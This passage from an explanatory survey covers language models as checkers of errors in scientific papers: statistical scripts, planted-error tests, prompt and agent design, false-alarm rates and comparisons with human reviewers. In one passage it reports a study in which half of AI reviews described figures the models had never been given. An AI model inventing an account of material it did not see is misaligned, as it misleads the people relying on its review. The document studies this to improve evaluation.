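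That count uses the strict key from the statcheck dispute. Excluding the 17 flags for *p*-values printed as .000 and Huynh–Feldt corrections leaves 43 correct flags and four false alarms, a precision of 91%. Three of the false alarms arose because the model misread "<" as ">", and the fourth because it mistook a one-tailed test for a two-tailed one. The miss occurred because Python stored a printed 4.00 as 4.0, which allowed too much rounding. Pleunes recommends the script to authors and reviewers, but left eight articles out of the test because the available files lacked their tables.

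For GRIM, Pleunes used a larger model, GPT-4o, and split the articles into 1,000-word pieces that overlapped by 200 words. The model also had to explain why each mean qualified for the test. The 40 test articles came from *Psychological Science*, and Brown and Heathers had already examined them for impossible means and marked those they found.

| Articles | Means the script flagged | Means Brown and Heathers marked | On both lists |
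|---|---|---|---|
| 14 with marked means | 46 | 61 | 20 |
| 16 with testable means, none marked | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 without testable means | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 117 | 61 | 20 |

Only 17.1% of the flags matched a marked mean, or 19.2% without the last ten articles, and the script found a third of the marked means. Brown warned that the marks probably omit some impossible means and include a few possible ones. But most of the false flags arose because the model had mistaken averages of continuous measurements for averages of whole numbers. The script also ignored scales that combine several questions. Of the 41 marked means it missed, 22 were in tables it couldn't read, seven had been paired with the wrong sample size, four were percentages, and eight were missed for no special reason.

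The arithmetic is easy in both programs, so the difference probably comes from how hard the inputs are to find. A result such as "*t*(28) = 2.20, *p* = .04" contains everything statcheck needs, but a mean's sample size may be two pages away from it, and the description of the rating scale may be somewhere else again. Both models are now old, and the 1,000-word pieces worked around their limits. A 2026 model can read the whole paper at once, but it still has to match each mean with the right sample size and scale.

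Checking only that a number appears in the paper is not enough. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers written by AI research agents, argues that this check misses the errors that matter most, where a real number is attached to the wrong thing. Models also leave things out. In *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025), models extracting data for meta-analyses had high precision but poor recall. Prompts written for the task raised recall by up to 15%.

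AI reviewers more easily find errors that are visible within one sentence. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Emad Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to a 2026 machine-learning conference and checked that each was detectable. Two open-weight models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, then reviewed the papers. Pixtral did best on *p*-value errors, such as a "significant" result with *p* = 0.08. It found 67% of them from the text alone, but only 36% of the cases where a number in the abstract or introduction contradicted the results. Qwen found 28% and 1%, respectively. Neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls where the tables show it rising.

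However, finding these *p*-value errors doesn't require recomputation, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the models would find a *p*-value that doesn't follow from its test statistic.

### The model and its instructions

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints and compared models, prompts and tools on the same papers. The errors were of four types: inconsistent numbers, faulty mathematics, misused citations and general problems, such as a method that contradicts the results. Each type included subtle, clear and blatant errors. One subtle numerical error changed 0.34 to 0.35 in an abstract while the body still gave 0.34. In a clear one, a sentence claimed a 200-fold speed-up for a computation cut from 13 hours to 6 minutes, but a 200-fold speed-up would cut it to about 4 minutes. A blatant one split a whole into 40% and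 75%.

Each paper had a clean copy and three altered copies, and an altered copy normally contained one error of each type. Six of the twelve reviewers were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each given either a one-sentence prompt or detailed instructions. Two more were Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs, using Opus 4.7 with the same two prompts. The other four were Skepthical, which the researchers built, and three publicly available reviewers.

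With the one-sentence prompt, which asked only for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Opus 36.7% and Gemini 11.9%. For the machine-learning errors, the figures were 63.9%, 43.9% and 11.1%. The best and worst of these three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in each field.

The detailed instructions were almost 6,000 words long and explained what to check and how. They raised Gemini's detection rate by 25 percentage points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning, Opus's by 17 and 28, and GPT-5.5's by 1 and 17. They also cut the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini roughly in half. A comparison that uses only a short prompt therefore partly measures what each model does by default when asked for a referee report.

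A 471-word prompt that named the four types of error and gave brief examples provided most of the benefit of the 6,000-word prompt. The table shows the percentage of numerical errors found, with astrophysics before the slash and machine learning after it.

| Reviewer | One sentence | 471 words | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 / 80.0 | 88.9 / 95.6 | 79.5 / 91.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 / 55.6 | 86.7 / 79.5 | 79.1 / 84.4 |
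| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3 / 4.4 | 28.9 / 64.4 | 57.8 / 57.8 |
| Claude Code | 42.2 / 42.2 | 88.9 / 91.1 | 91.1 / 86.7 |

Each field had only about 45 numerical errors, and the margins of error are mostly between 8 and 19 points, so most of the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. Among the remaining systems, Skepthical found 80.0% and 91.1% of the numerical errors. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reviewed only the astrophysics papers, found 53.3%. Two small open models trained specifically for reviewing never found more than 6.7%.

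Alharbi also tested the effect of instructions. The two models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review. Telling them to check the abstract's numbers against the results and the text against the figures raised this to 22.2%, but these older models still missed most of the errors.

### Code, passages and figures

Claude Code benefited most from detailed instructions. With the same model and tools, replacing the one-sentence prompt with a detailed one raised its total detection rate from 28.8% to 61.0% in astrophysics and from 34.4% to 73.3% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues found in the astrophysics logs that the agent read the PDF and replied when given the one-sentence prompt, but wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check the papers when given the detailed one.

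The scripts explain at most part of the gain. Opus improved by 17 and 28 points from the same instructions without being able to run anything, and with only 21 scripts for 60 paper copies, at least 39 copies had none. Comparing Claude Code with plain Opus when both had the detailed prompt gives a better estimate of what the tools contributed. In astrophysics, the tools added 12 points on numerical errors and 16 on mathematics. In machine learning, where the papers contain fewer equations, they made no measurable difference. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code found fewer errors than plain Opus in both fields.

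Skepthical uses fixed code for calculations instead of leaving them to a model. Two models from different companies separately list the numerical statements in the paper under review, each with a quotation and the kind of check it needs. The program keeps only the statements both models agree on. A third model then reads each quotation without seeing the extracted number and must give the same number. Finally, the code runs one of eleven checks, such as adding up a table row or testing whether percentages sum to 100. The checks don't include GRIM or recomputing *p*-values, so an experimenter would have to add those.

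This procedure makes each calculation easy to audit, but in astrophysics Skepthical found fewer numerical errors than Claude Code, which was free to choose what to calculate. Skepthical's reviews identified 36 numerical errors in that field, but their numerical section identified only 27 of them. That section missed the other nine because the models had never selected those statements for checking.

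Enforcing a step helped more when the agent otherwise skipped it entirely. Claude Code could download the papers that a preprint cited but never did, according to its logs. Skepthical always tried to download them, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code. It had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature in training.

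OpenAIReview checks a paper passage by passage, comparing each passage with its neighbours and with a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. Nguyen and colleagues found that this raised GPT-5.5's detection of false claims from 67% to 83% and of experimental errors from 67% to 85%. GPT-5.5 was weak at detecting small mathematical edits, and the procedure raised that rate by less than two percentage points. Weaker models benefited more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall detection rate rose from 31% to 56%, still below GPT-5.5's rate with a single prompt. The researchers ran all the models without their reasoning mode, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

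A reviewer can also fail at the reporting step. In the same test, an open-source system that used DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 20.7% of the errors, fewer than the same model found with a single prompt. Reviewer3, a commercial system, found 26.5%. Both usually give only the five to ten most important comments, so they may have left out errors they noticed. An experimenter who wants to measure detection should ask for every error and set no limit on the number of comments.

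Giving a reviewer more material can also make it worse at finding errors. In Alharbi's test, adding the figures to the text lowered Qwen's detection rate from 11% to 6% and Pixtral's from 18% to 14% under the ordinary prompt. It also made both models score the papers more generously. Without the figures, half of the reviews described figures the models had not been given. A check of means and *p*-values can leave out the figures, unless a figure contains numbers the check needs.

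### False alarms and the judges

Zubeldia and colleagues used the clean copies to estimate what share of each reviewer's flags were clearly false. In astrophysics, the share was below 9% for every system except the two small open models. In machine learning, it was between 11.5% and 22.7% for the three plain models with detailed instructions and below 10% for the other large systems. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. When flags from the large systems were pooled, 30% of those about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of those about general problems.

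The percentage of a reviewer's flags that are false can rise even when it raises fewer false flags. On the machine-learning papers, the detailed instructions cut GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but they also cut its total flags from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

False alarms also change the comparison between simple and elaborate systems. With the 471-word prompt, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of all astrophysics errors and 76.1% of those in machine learning, almost the same as Skepthical's 70.6% and 76.7%. But 17% and 21% of its flags on clean papers were false, compared with 3% and 4% of Skepthical's. Skepthical cost $2.41 per paper and the single calls about 50 cents, but the lower rate of false flags may justify the higher price for a supervisor who has to investigate every flag.

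These false-alarm figures are less certain than the detection rates. Three models from different companies scored detection by comparing each review with the list of planted errors, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. A similar panel judged whether flags about general problems on clean papers were false, but it had no such list, and its verdicts correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58. The researchers checked mathematics flags with Skepthical's own checking module, although Skepthical was one of the systems being tested.

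One of the researchers also scored detection for a single astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher and the panel agreed in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high. Nobody checked the false-alarm verdicts this way.

Nguyen and colleagues collected votes from users of a public version of OpenAIReview, but didn't measure precision. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A model sorted the disliked comments by reason and labeled 109 as false alarms, the most common reason. Only 2.5% of the comments received a vote, so the ratio may not reflect what most users thought.

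### Choosing a set-up

The model should be one that the experiment's supervisors could use, but testing only one model can be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues pooled the findings of six models and reached 83.3%, almost 12 points above the best single model. An experimenter should also save every output, because companies withdraw old model versions and it may soon be impossible to repeat the experiment exactly.

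The **prompt** determines which step the test measures. With "Check the numbers for consistency", the reviewer must think of the GRIM test, which involves multiplying a mean by its sample size. With an instruction to run GRIM on every mean of whole-number ratings, the reviewer only has to find those means and their sample sizes and run the check. Comparing results from the two prompts shows how many errors the reviewer misses because it doesn't think of the check. The experimenter should use other papers to settle the wording before the test begins.

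The reviewer should be required to use code for arithmetic but left free to search the whole paper for numbers to check. Combining the two approaches may work better than using either alone. In astrophysics, the numerical errors that Skepthical and Claude Code found overlapped barely more than expected by chance. If their misses were independent, the two together would find about 98% of the errors. The experimenter should log every script to check that the reviewer used the tools it was offered.

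The **number of runs** matters less than how the experimenter combines them. Pleunes took the most frequent of three outputs, which suits extraction because a printed number has one correct reading, but works poorly for finding errors. Suppose a reviewer has a 40% chance of finding an error in each run. Requiring at least two of three runs to find it lowers the chance to 35%, while accepting a finding from any run raises it to 78%. Real gains are smaller, as o3's repeated runs on SPOT showed, because some errors are hard to find in every run. Accepting every finding also adds false alarms, so the experimenter should report the average single-run result as well as the combined one.

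The last choice is **who scores** the reviews. In Alharbi's study, Pixtral proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged the reviews. Alharbi rescored 63 of the judgements and agreed with 92.1% of them, give or take about seven points. That supports Pixtral's judgements, but Pixtral may still have found its own errors easier to spot. It is safer to use a judge that neither planted the errors nor wrote the reviews, and to have people rescore a random sample.

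Code can do part of the scoring for statistical errors by checking whether a flag names a number in the answer key. Nguyen and colleagues counted a detection only if the comment quoted the altered text and a model accepted the explanation. If the error is a mean that is impossible for its group size, the scorer should also accept a comment that quotes only the group size.

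## Counting false alarms

A reviewer that finds nearly every planted error can still waste most of a supervisor's time on false alarms, because papers contain far more correct numbers than wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 reported numbers, of which 5% are wrong. It finds 90% of the wrong numbers but also flags 3% of the correct ones. That gives 45 true flags and about 29 false ones, a precision of 61%. If only 1% of the numbers are wrong, the same reviewer raises 9 true flags and about 30 false ones, and precision falls to 23%.

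The general formula is

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the base rate (the share of numbers that are wrong), *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of correct numbers that the reviewer flags. The table keeps *d* at 90% and *f* at 3%.

| Share of numbers wrong | True flags per 1,000 numbers | False flags per 1,000 numbers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 15 | 97% |
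| 5% | 45 | 28.5 | 61% |
| 1% | 9 | 29.7 | 23% |

Tests with planted errors often resemble the top row, because the experimenter wants many errors to score. A precision of 97% in such a test is weak evidence of precision on real papers. The experimenter should measure *d* and *f* and then calculate precision for a realistic base rate. In the large psychology count, for example, 1.4% of *p*-values were decision errors. At that rate, this reviewer's precision would be 30%.

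When errors are rare, better detection hardly improves precision. With 1% of numbers wrong, raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% lifts precision from 23% to 25%, while halving the false-alarm rate *f* instead lifts it to 38%. Yet detection has improved most visibly. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI checkers on errors in policy-evaluation research, and the best detection rate rose from about 30% to 99% in a year and a half. The 99% applies to papers with a single error, and they measured precision on a different, earlier model.

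To reach 90% precision at a 1% base rate, a reviewer with this detection rate could flag only one in 1,000 correct numbers. A small test can't confirm a rate that low, because a reviewer that flags 3% of correct numbers still has a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 100 of them. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 correct numbers with no false alarms, and more if false alarms cluster in certain papers. Someone also has to check the apparent false alarms, because the answer key may be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) found that most of the audited answers marked wrong reflected bad reference solutions, graders or questions.

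### Two rates with one name

In the example with 5% of numbers wrong, 3% of the correct numbers are flagged, and these false flags make up 39% of all flags. Papers call both percentages the false-positive rate. Statisticians usually keep that name for the first and call the second the false discovery rate.

In late 2024, news reports warned of toxic flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. Because of an arithmetic mistake, the underlying study had put the level of a key chemical above the safe limit, when it was actually a tenth of the limit. Researchers soon showed that a language model could have caught the mistake in seconds, according to Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025). This inspired The Black Spatula Project, whose volunteers use language models to look for errors in papers. They had analysed about 500 papers by early 2025.

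Heise's *No more calculation errors?* gives the project's false alarm rate as around 10%, which could mean 10% of flags or 10% of sound papers. The blogger lennxa, in *ai checks papers for errors*, quotes a passage from the Nature report that says the system is wrong about an error around 10% of the time. Lennxa takes this as a share of flags, which fits the quoted wording better. On that reading, if the system reports 100 errors in 100,000 papers, ten are false. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the sound papers, there would be nearly 10,000 false alarms.

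In an open-ended review, we can measure only the share of flags that are false, because nobody can count all the correct statements in a paper. With a list of testable numbers, we can also measure the share of correct numbers that are flagged. The share of papers with at least one flag is much less useful than either measure. If a paper contains 100 correct numbers and no wrong ones, a reviewer that flags 3% of correct numbers still has a 95% chance of flagging the paper.

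### A checker that flagged 99% of papers

*To Err Is Human*, published in December 2025, shows how to add the missing measurements to a count of flags. Its checker used GPT-5 to list objective mistakes, then used it again to remove false alarms. On 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues, the checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

People checked 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 as mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. The researchers drew those papers at random, but only from the roughly 27% in which the checker had flagged a potentially substantive mistake. Its flags in the other papers may be less reliable. The researchers also judged their own checker's flags, so they may have been generous.

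To measure the detection rate, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that team members had co-written. The checker found 60% of them on average over three runs, doing best on formulas (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%).

Multiplying the number of flags by precision and dividing by the detection rate gives a rough estimate of the true number of mistakes, here 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or about 6.5 per paper. Missed errors therefore outnumber false alarms, and 4.7 is probably too low as a count of mistakes per paper. However, the estimate mixes natural errors with planted ones and assumes that the 60 papers represent the rest.

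A supervisor who wanted only the 86 substantive mistakes would have had to read all 316 flags to find them. Relying on the checker's severity labels would have saved time but missed 24 of the 86.

The study's figure for repairs also depends on the denominator. According to the abstract, the checker can propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified, but that figure is 157 of the 207 mistakes for which it proposed a fix. It proposed none for another 33, so it correctly fixed 65% of all 240.

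False alarms typically came from misreading the paper or its notation. In one case, the PDF-to-text conversion dropped a square root, which made a correct formula look wrong. In another, the checker misread the indentation of an algorithm and attached an "else" to the wrong "if". Someone who looks at the original page can dismiss flags like these quickly.

### The astrophysics audit

A much more public count circulated online in November 2026. Casey Handmer, a physicist and entrepreneur, had used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit astrophysics papers. He announced that the audit had found nearly 1,000 major errors in 50,000 papers, and its website lists 872.

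*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) first objected to the denominator of the error rate. The audit screened the 50,000 papers only for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and found very little. The 872 alleged errors came from a closer check of 659 papers, starting with the 200 most cited. That is 1.3 per paper, whereas the announcement suggested about two per hundred papers.

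Durrett is a computer scientist, so Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of the flags on papers he knew. The first flag on the list concerns a 2015 paper that simulated how the chemical content of galaxies changes over time. According to the audit, the simulations agree with observations only if one mixes calibrations, the formulas that convert a galaxy's light into an estimate of its chemical content. Torrey thought the paper's claim of agreement was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. The audit's proposed correction also relied on a calibration that researchers in the field generally avoid because of its known uncertainty. Torrey had co-written one of the papers that criticise the claim, so he had no obvious motive to defend it.

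Durrett concludes that many of the flagged errors are the AI's mistakes. A few flags on papers that one expert happened to know are enough to show that the list contains false alarms, but not to estimate how many. Astrophysicists could estimate the precision to within about ten percentage points by checking a random 100 of the 872. Handmer does not appear to have replied publicly or corrected the list.

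### Checks by mathematicians

Mathematicians reported better experiences in October 2026. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. One was Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol pointed out a faulty proof step that a co-author had noticed some months earlier. The theorem still seems to hold. Other flags were counterexamples to published theorems.

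Five correct flags out of five is weak evidence of perfect precision, since a checker whose flags are right only 55% of the time would get the same result about once in 20 tries. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

Tim Gehrunger describes a larger survey in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Gehrunger and colleagues at MathArena, which tests models on mathematics, had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of papers on arXiv and search for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then verified and graded for severity, though Gehrunger doesn't say whether by people or models.

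| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, but the meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The model found a counterexample in 64% of the older papers, but only about one in eleven of those papers had a major error. Someone who doesn't count literal gaps as mistakes would call 43% of the flagged papers false alarms, even if every counterexample is valid. An answer key therefore needs a rule for trivial faults before scoring starts.

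The 1.5% for newer papers represents only two papers, but at the older rate there would have been about eight. Gehrunger thinks some authors now run an AI check before posting, and adds that a model may have more trouble finding errors in AI-written arguments. If authors are removing errors first, fewer of the papers that reach later reviewers will contain them. For a reviewer that catches 90% of papers with major errors and wrongly flags 3% of the others, precision would fall from 66% at the older rate to 31% at the newer one.

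A true flag can also point to the less important problem. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) received a report, possibly written with AI, that correctly disproved a lemma in one of their papers. The main theorem of that section didn't depend on the lemma. The report missed an error earlier in the paper, an incorrect description of a key definition that all the later results relied on.

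### Why a computable answer helps

Anyone who can follow the algebra can settle the mathematical flags by checking whether each counterexample satisfies the theorem's conditions and breaks its conclusion. The astrophysics flag is harder to settle because whether "simulations match observations" is too generous depends on how close a match has to be and which calibrations the field trusts. Much of that information isn't in the paper.

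Software can discard some bad flags before a person sees them. A program can put a proposed counterexample into the theorem, or multiply a mean by its group size, and drop the flag if the calculation doesn't support it. A second model can reread a judgement about a claim, but it may share the first model's misconceptions about the field.

The models, fields and checkers all differed, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. On Zubeldia and colleagues' clean preprints, flags about mathematics were false far more often than flags about general problems, which seems to contradict it. But a wrong claim about an equation is easy to refute, while a complaint about a paper's method is hard to prove false, so a low count of false alarms may only mean that nobody could settle whether the flags were right.

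Calculation doesn't remove every false alarm either. As Pleunes's GRIM script showed, it can filter out arithmetic errors but not wrong inputs. With a computable check, though, the supervisor can reliably reach the answer quickly, by looking up the mean, the group size and the type of data and doing one multiplication.

### The cost of checking each flag

The time a supervisor spends per real error is the time per flag divided by precision. If a flag takes five minutes to check, finding each real error takes about eight minutes at 61% precision and 22 minutes at 23%. If a flag takes an hour, as a dispute about calibrations easily could, finding each real error at 23% precision takes more than four hours. At an hour per flag, checking all 872 astrophysics flags would take one expert about 22 weeks of full-time work.

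Running the model costs little compared with having people check its flags. The GPT-5 checker in *To Err Is Human* cost less than $0.50 per paper, or less than $1,250 for all 2,500. It raised about 11,650 flags, which would take one person almost a year of full-time work to check at ten minutes each. By contrast, Castillo-Ramirez says that verifying one concrete counterexample takes a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

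Early on, the Black Spatula Project had trouble checking the errors its models reported. Analysing a paper cost between 15 cents and a few dollars, but an expert in the subject had to check every alleged error, and the project's founder, Steve Newman, called finding those experts its greatest bottleneck. The project's website still has a sign-up sheet for specialists willing to verify the models' results.

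lennxa considers false positives a small issue, since such a system only has to do more good than harm. There is something to this. At a 1% base rate, the reviewer in the opening example cuts 1,000 numbers to 39 flags that contain nine of the ten errors. For someone who would otherwise check every number, that is a large saving, even though three flags in four are wrong. It is a much worse bargain if the flags go public before anyone has checked them, because then the authors do the checking and their reputations may suffer in the meantime.

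Supervisors can't yet save time by checking only the flags a model is unsure about. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the models' confidence scores were too unreliable to show when human review is unnecessary. An experimenter should therefore record how long each flag takes to check, including the false ones, and report confirmed errors per hour of checking as well as precision. Two reviewers with equal precision can differ greatly in how many confirmed errors they yield per hour. A flag that gives the page numbers and the calculation "3.57 × 20 = 71.4" takes a minute to check, while one that only calls the means in a table inconsistent leaves the supervisor to find the problem again.

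## People, AI reviewers and teams compared

An AI reviewer improves a supervisor's detection rate only if it finds errors the supervisor would have missed. The number of such errors depends on how well people do without help, and a large trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, gives a baseline.

### What people find on their own

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers for one journal. They planted nine major and five minor methodological errors in each paper, and randomly assigned the reviewers to a day of face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Reviewers received the first paper before the training, the second two to three months after it, and the third about six months later. They knew the papers were part of a study, and they were unpaid.

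On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. They most often noticed biased randomisation, meaning that something other than chance influenced which patients got which treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues especially warn editors about errors concerning a study's context.

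Reviewers differed widely in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of scientific publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the reviewers who found 2.58 errors on average. If they had all been equally good and differed only by luck, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. An experimenter who recruits only five or ten supervisors may therefore get an unusually strong or weak group by chance.

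Journals usually use more than one reviewer. Three reviewers working independently would together find at most 64% of the major errors in the first paper, and fewer if some errors are hard for everyone to find.

Training helped little. According to a summary on a website run by the preprint advocacy group ASAPbio, both trained groups at first found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but six months later the benefit was no longer apparent. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on review quality, although results varied a good deal between trials. The slight rise from 2.58 to 3.0 errors isn't clear evidence of learning either. Only reviewers who had finished one paper received the next, so their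 number fell from 522 to 418, and the less careful ones may have dropped out.

These were errors of method, so the figures don't measure how often people notice an impossible mean. Half of the articles Brown and Heathers tested had passed peer review with at least one apparently impossible mean. But that count leaves out any errors reviewers caught before publication, so we can't calculate a detection rate from it.

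### Fifteen models on the same manuscripts

In October 2026, Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues posted a medRxiv preprint testing 15 language models on the *BMJ* manuscripts. To reduce the risk that the models had memorised the material, the researchers added a second set of papers, made from randomised trials published in 2026 and containing the same 14 types of error.

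A Polish news report, Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, gives detection rates of 53% to 96% for the models and 27% for people. Claude Opus 5.5 did best and reached 99% on the newer papers. An earlier Russian report, Gomenyuk's (2026) *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, also gives 99% as the top score, followed by 94% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 86% for GPT-6 Luna. The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per manuscript, while the human reviewers needed nearly two hours.

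The 27% is lower than all three shares that Schroter and colleagues give for major errors, so it probably includes minor errors too.

The *BMJ* had put the test papers and a description of the planted errors on its website many years earlier, and any of the models may have trained on them. Memorization probably doesn't explain Opus 5.5's score, since the model did even better on the new papers. But a model that had memorized the old description would still have a list of the 14 types of error to look for.

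The conditions also differed. Geekweek notes that the human reviewers did not know the manuscripts contained planted errors. If the models were told to look for methodological errors, they had an advantage, and probably not a small one. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, longer instructions raised one model's detection rate by 40 percentage points.

Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored each review against a fixed answer key, with the name of the model that wrote it removed. Both judges come from Anthropic, which also makes Opus 5.5, and a judge may more readily recognise that a review has identified an error if the review resembles its own writing. This could have decided the order of the top two models, Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which are only a few points apart. It can't explain the gap between models and people, because the same judges gave GPT-6.1 Sol 94%.

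Part of that gap could come from judges being lenient towards every model, though. In Zhang and Abernethy's test, changing only the judge moved o3's score from 48% to 80%. Having the two judges rescore a sample of the old human reviews would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring.

Gomenyuk reports no false-alarm rate. A model can find more of the 14 errors planted in the manuscript by raising more objections, and one that raised 60 could find 96% of the errors with a precision of only 22%. Gomenyuk recommends treating the models like a spellchecker rather than a replacement for reviewers, partly because an error in an article doesn't always mean the study behind it was flawed.

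### Rating each criticism

When experts rate each criticism separately, a study can count the incorrect ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The rating took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism.

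GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combined all three, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did not differ significantly from the top-rated human. The humans did better on correctness alone, because the AI reviewers raised more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human did. Most of these occurred because the models lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions, failed to keep track of the contents of long papers and their supplements, or exaggerated minor issues. The difficulty with long papers matters most for checking consistency between distant tables.

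The design favored the AI reviewers in one way and the human reviewers in another. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper and averaged 4.2, while the human reviews averaged 8.8, so the models could leave out their weaker points. But the researchers compared the models with whichever human scored best on each paper, and a top score is partly luck.

If *BMJ* reviewers wrote about as much as *Nature*'s, a typical reviewer made nine points, too few to cover 14 planted errors even if the reviewer noticed them all. The 27% baseline would then partly reflect how much people write. An experimenter who wants to know what people can find should ask them for every error, as one would ask an AI reviewer.

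Overall ratings of reviews are further removed from scoring against an answer key. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than well-paid experts' reviews by every measure they could construct. In one part of the study, GPT-5.5 chose reviews by Claude over the experts' reports in 132 decided comparisons, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). The judge and the reviewer came from different companies, which avoids one of the problems in Rust's study, but both are language models and may favour the same kind of prose.

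King and Worthington also cite two comparisons with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. A well-organised review can earn a high rating and still miss an impossible mean, so ratings can't replace an answer key in a test of error detection.

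### Rerunning the analysis

The reviewers described so far mostly read papers. Social scientists also check published work through computational reproduction, which means running the original code on the original data and comparing the output with the article. Computational reproduction and reading catch different errors.

Suppose 19 people give ratings from 1 to 7 that add up to 66, a twentieth skips the question, and the survey software records the gap as a 9. An analyst who forgets to remove the 9 gets a mean of 3.75 for 20 people instead of 3.47 for 19. The wrong mean passes GRIM because 3.75 × 20 is 75, a whole number, and rerunning the code gives 3.75 again. Somebody has to read the code or look at the data to find the mistake. Reading the code wouldn't reveal a typing error in a table, but comparing the table with the code's output would reveal it immediately.

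*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (*PNAS*, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 288 social scientists to 103 teams of about three. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with as little guidance as possible. Each team tried to reproduce published results, looked for coding errors and proposed robustness checks, which test whether a finding survives other reasonable ways of analysing the data.

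| Team | Reproduced the results | Major coding errors found |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | most |
| People assisted by ChatGPT | 91% | fewer |
| Led by ChatGPT | 37% | fewest |

The difference between 94% for people alone and 91% for people with assistance is tiny. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference amounts to one team's result, and the true effect of assistance could be anywhere from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of nearly 10. Even a perfect assistant could have added only six points to the score of people alone.

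Human-only teams found significantly more major coding errors than AI-assisted teams. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), reports that AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more per team than AI-led teams. Results for reproduction and error detection can differ because, as noted above, a team can rerun faulty code successfully without noticing the fault.

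AI-led teams also proposed weaker robustness checks and took longer. The researchers think their 37% is probably a lower bound on what AI can do. They used a version of ChatGPT from 2025 or earlier, since the paper's first version appeared in 2025. In Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's test, the best detection rate rose from about 30% around that time to five in six by February 2026. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an assistant can make experts worse at finding errors, but weak evidence of how well today's models would do if they led the work.

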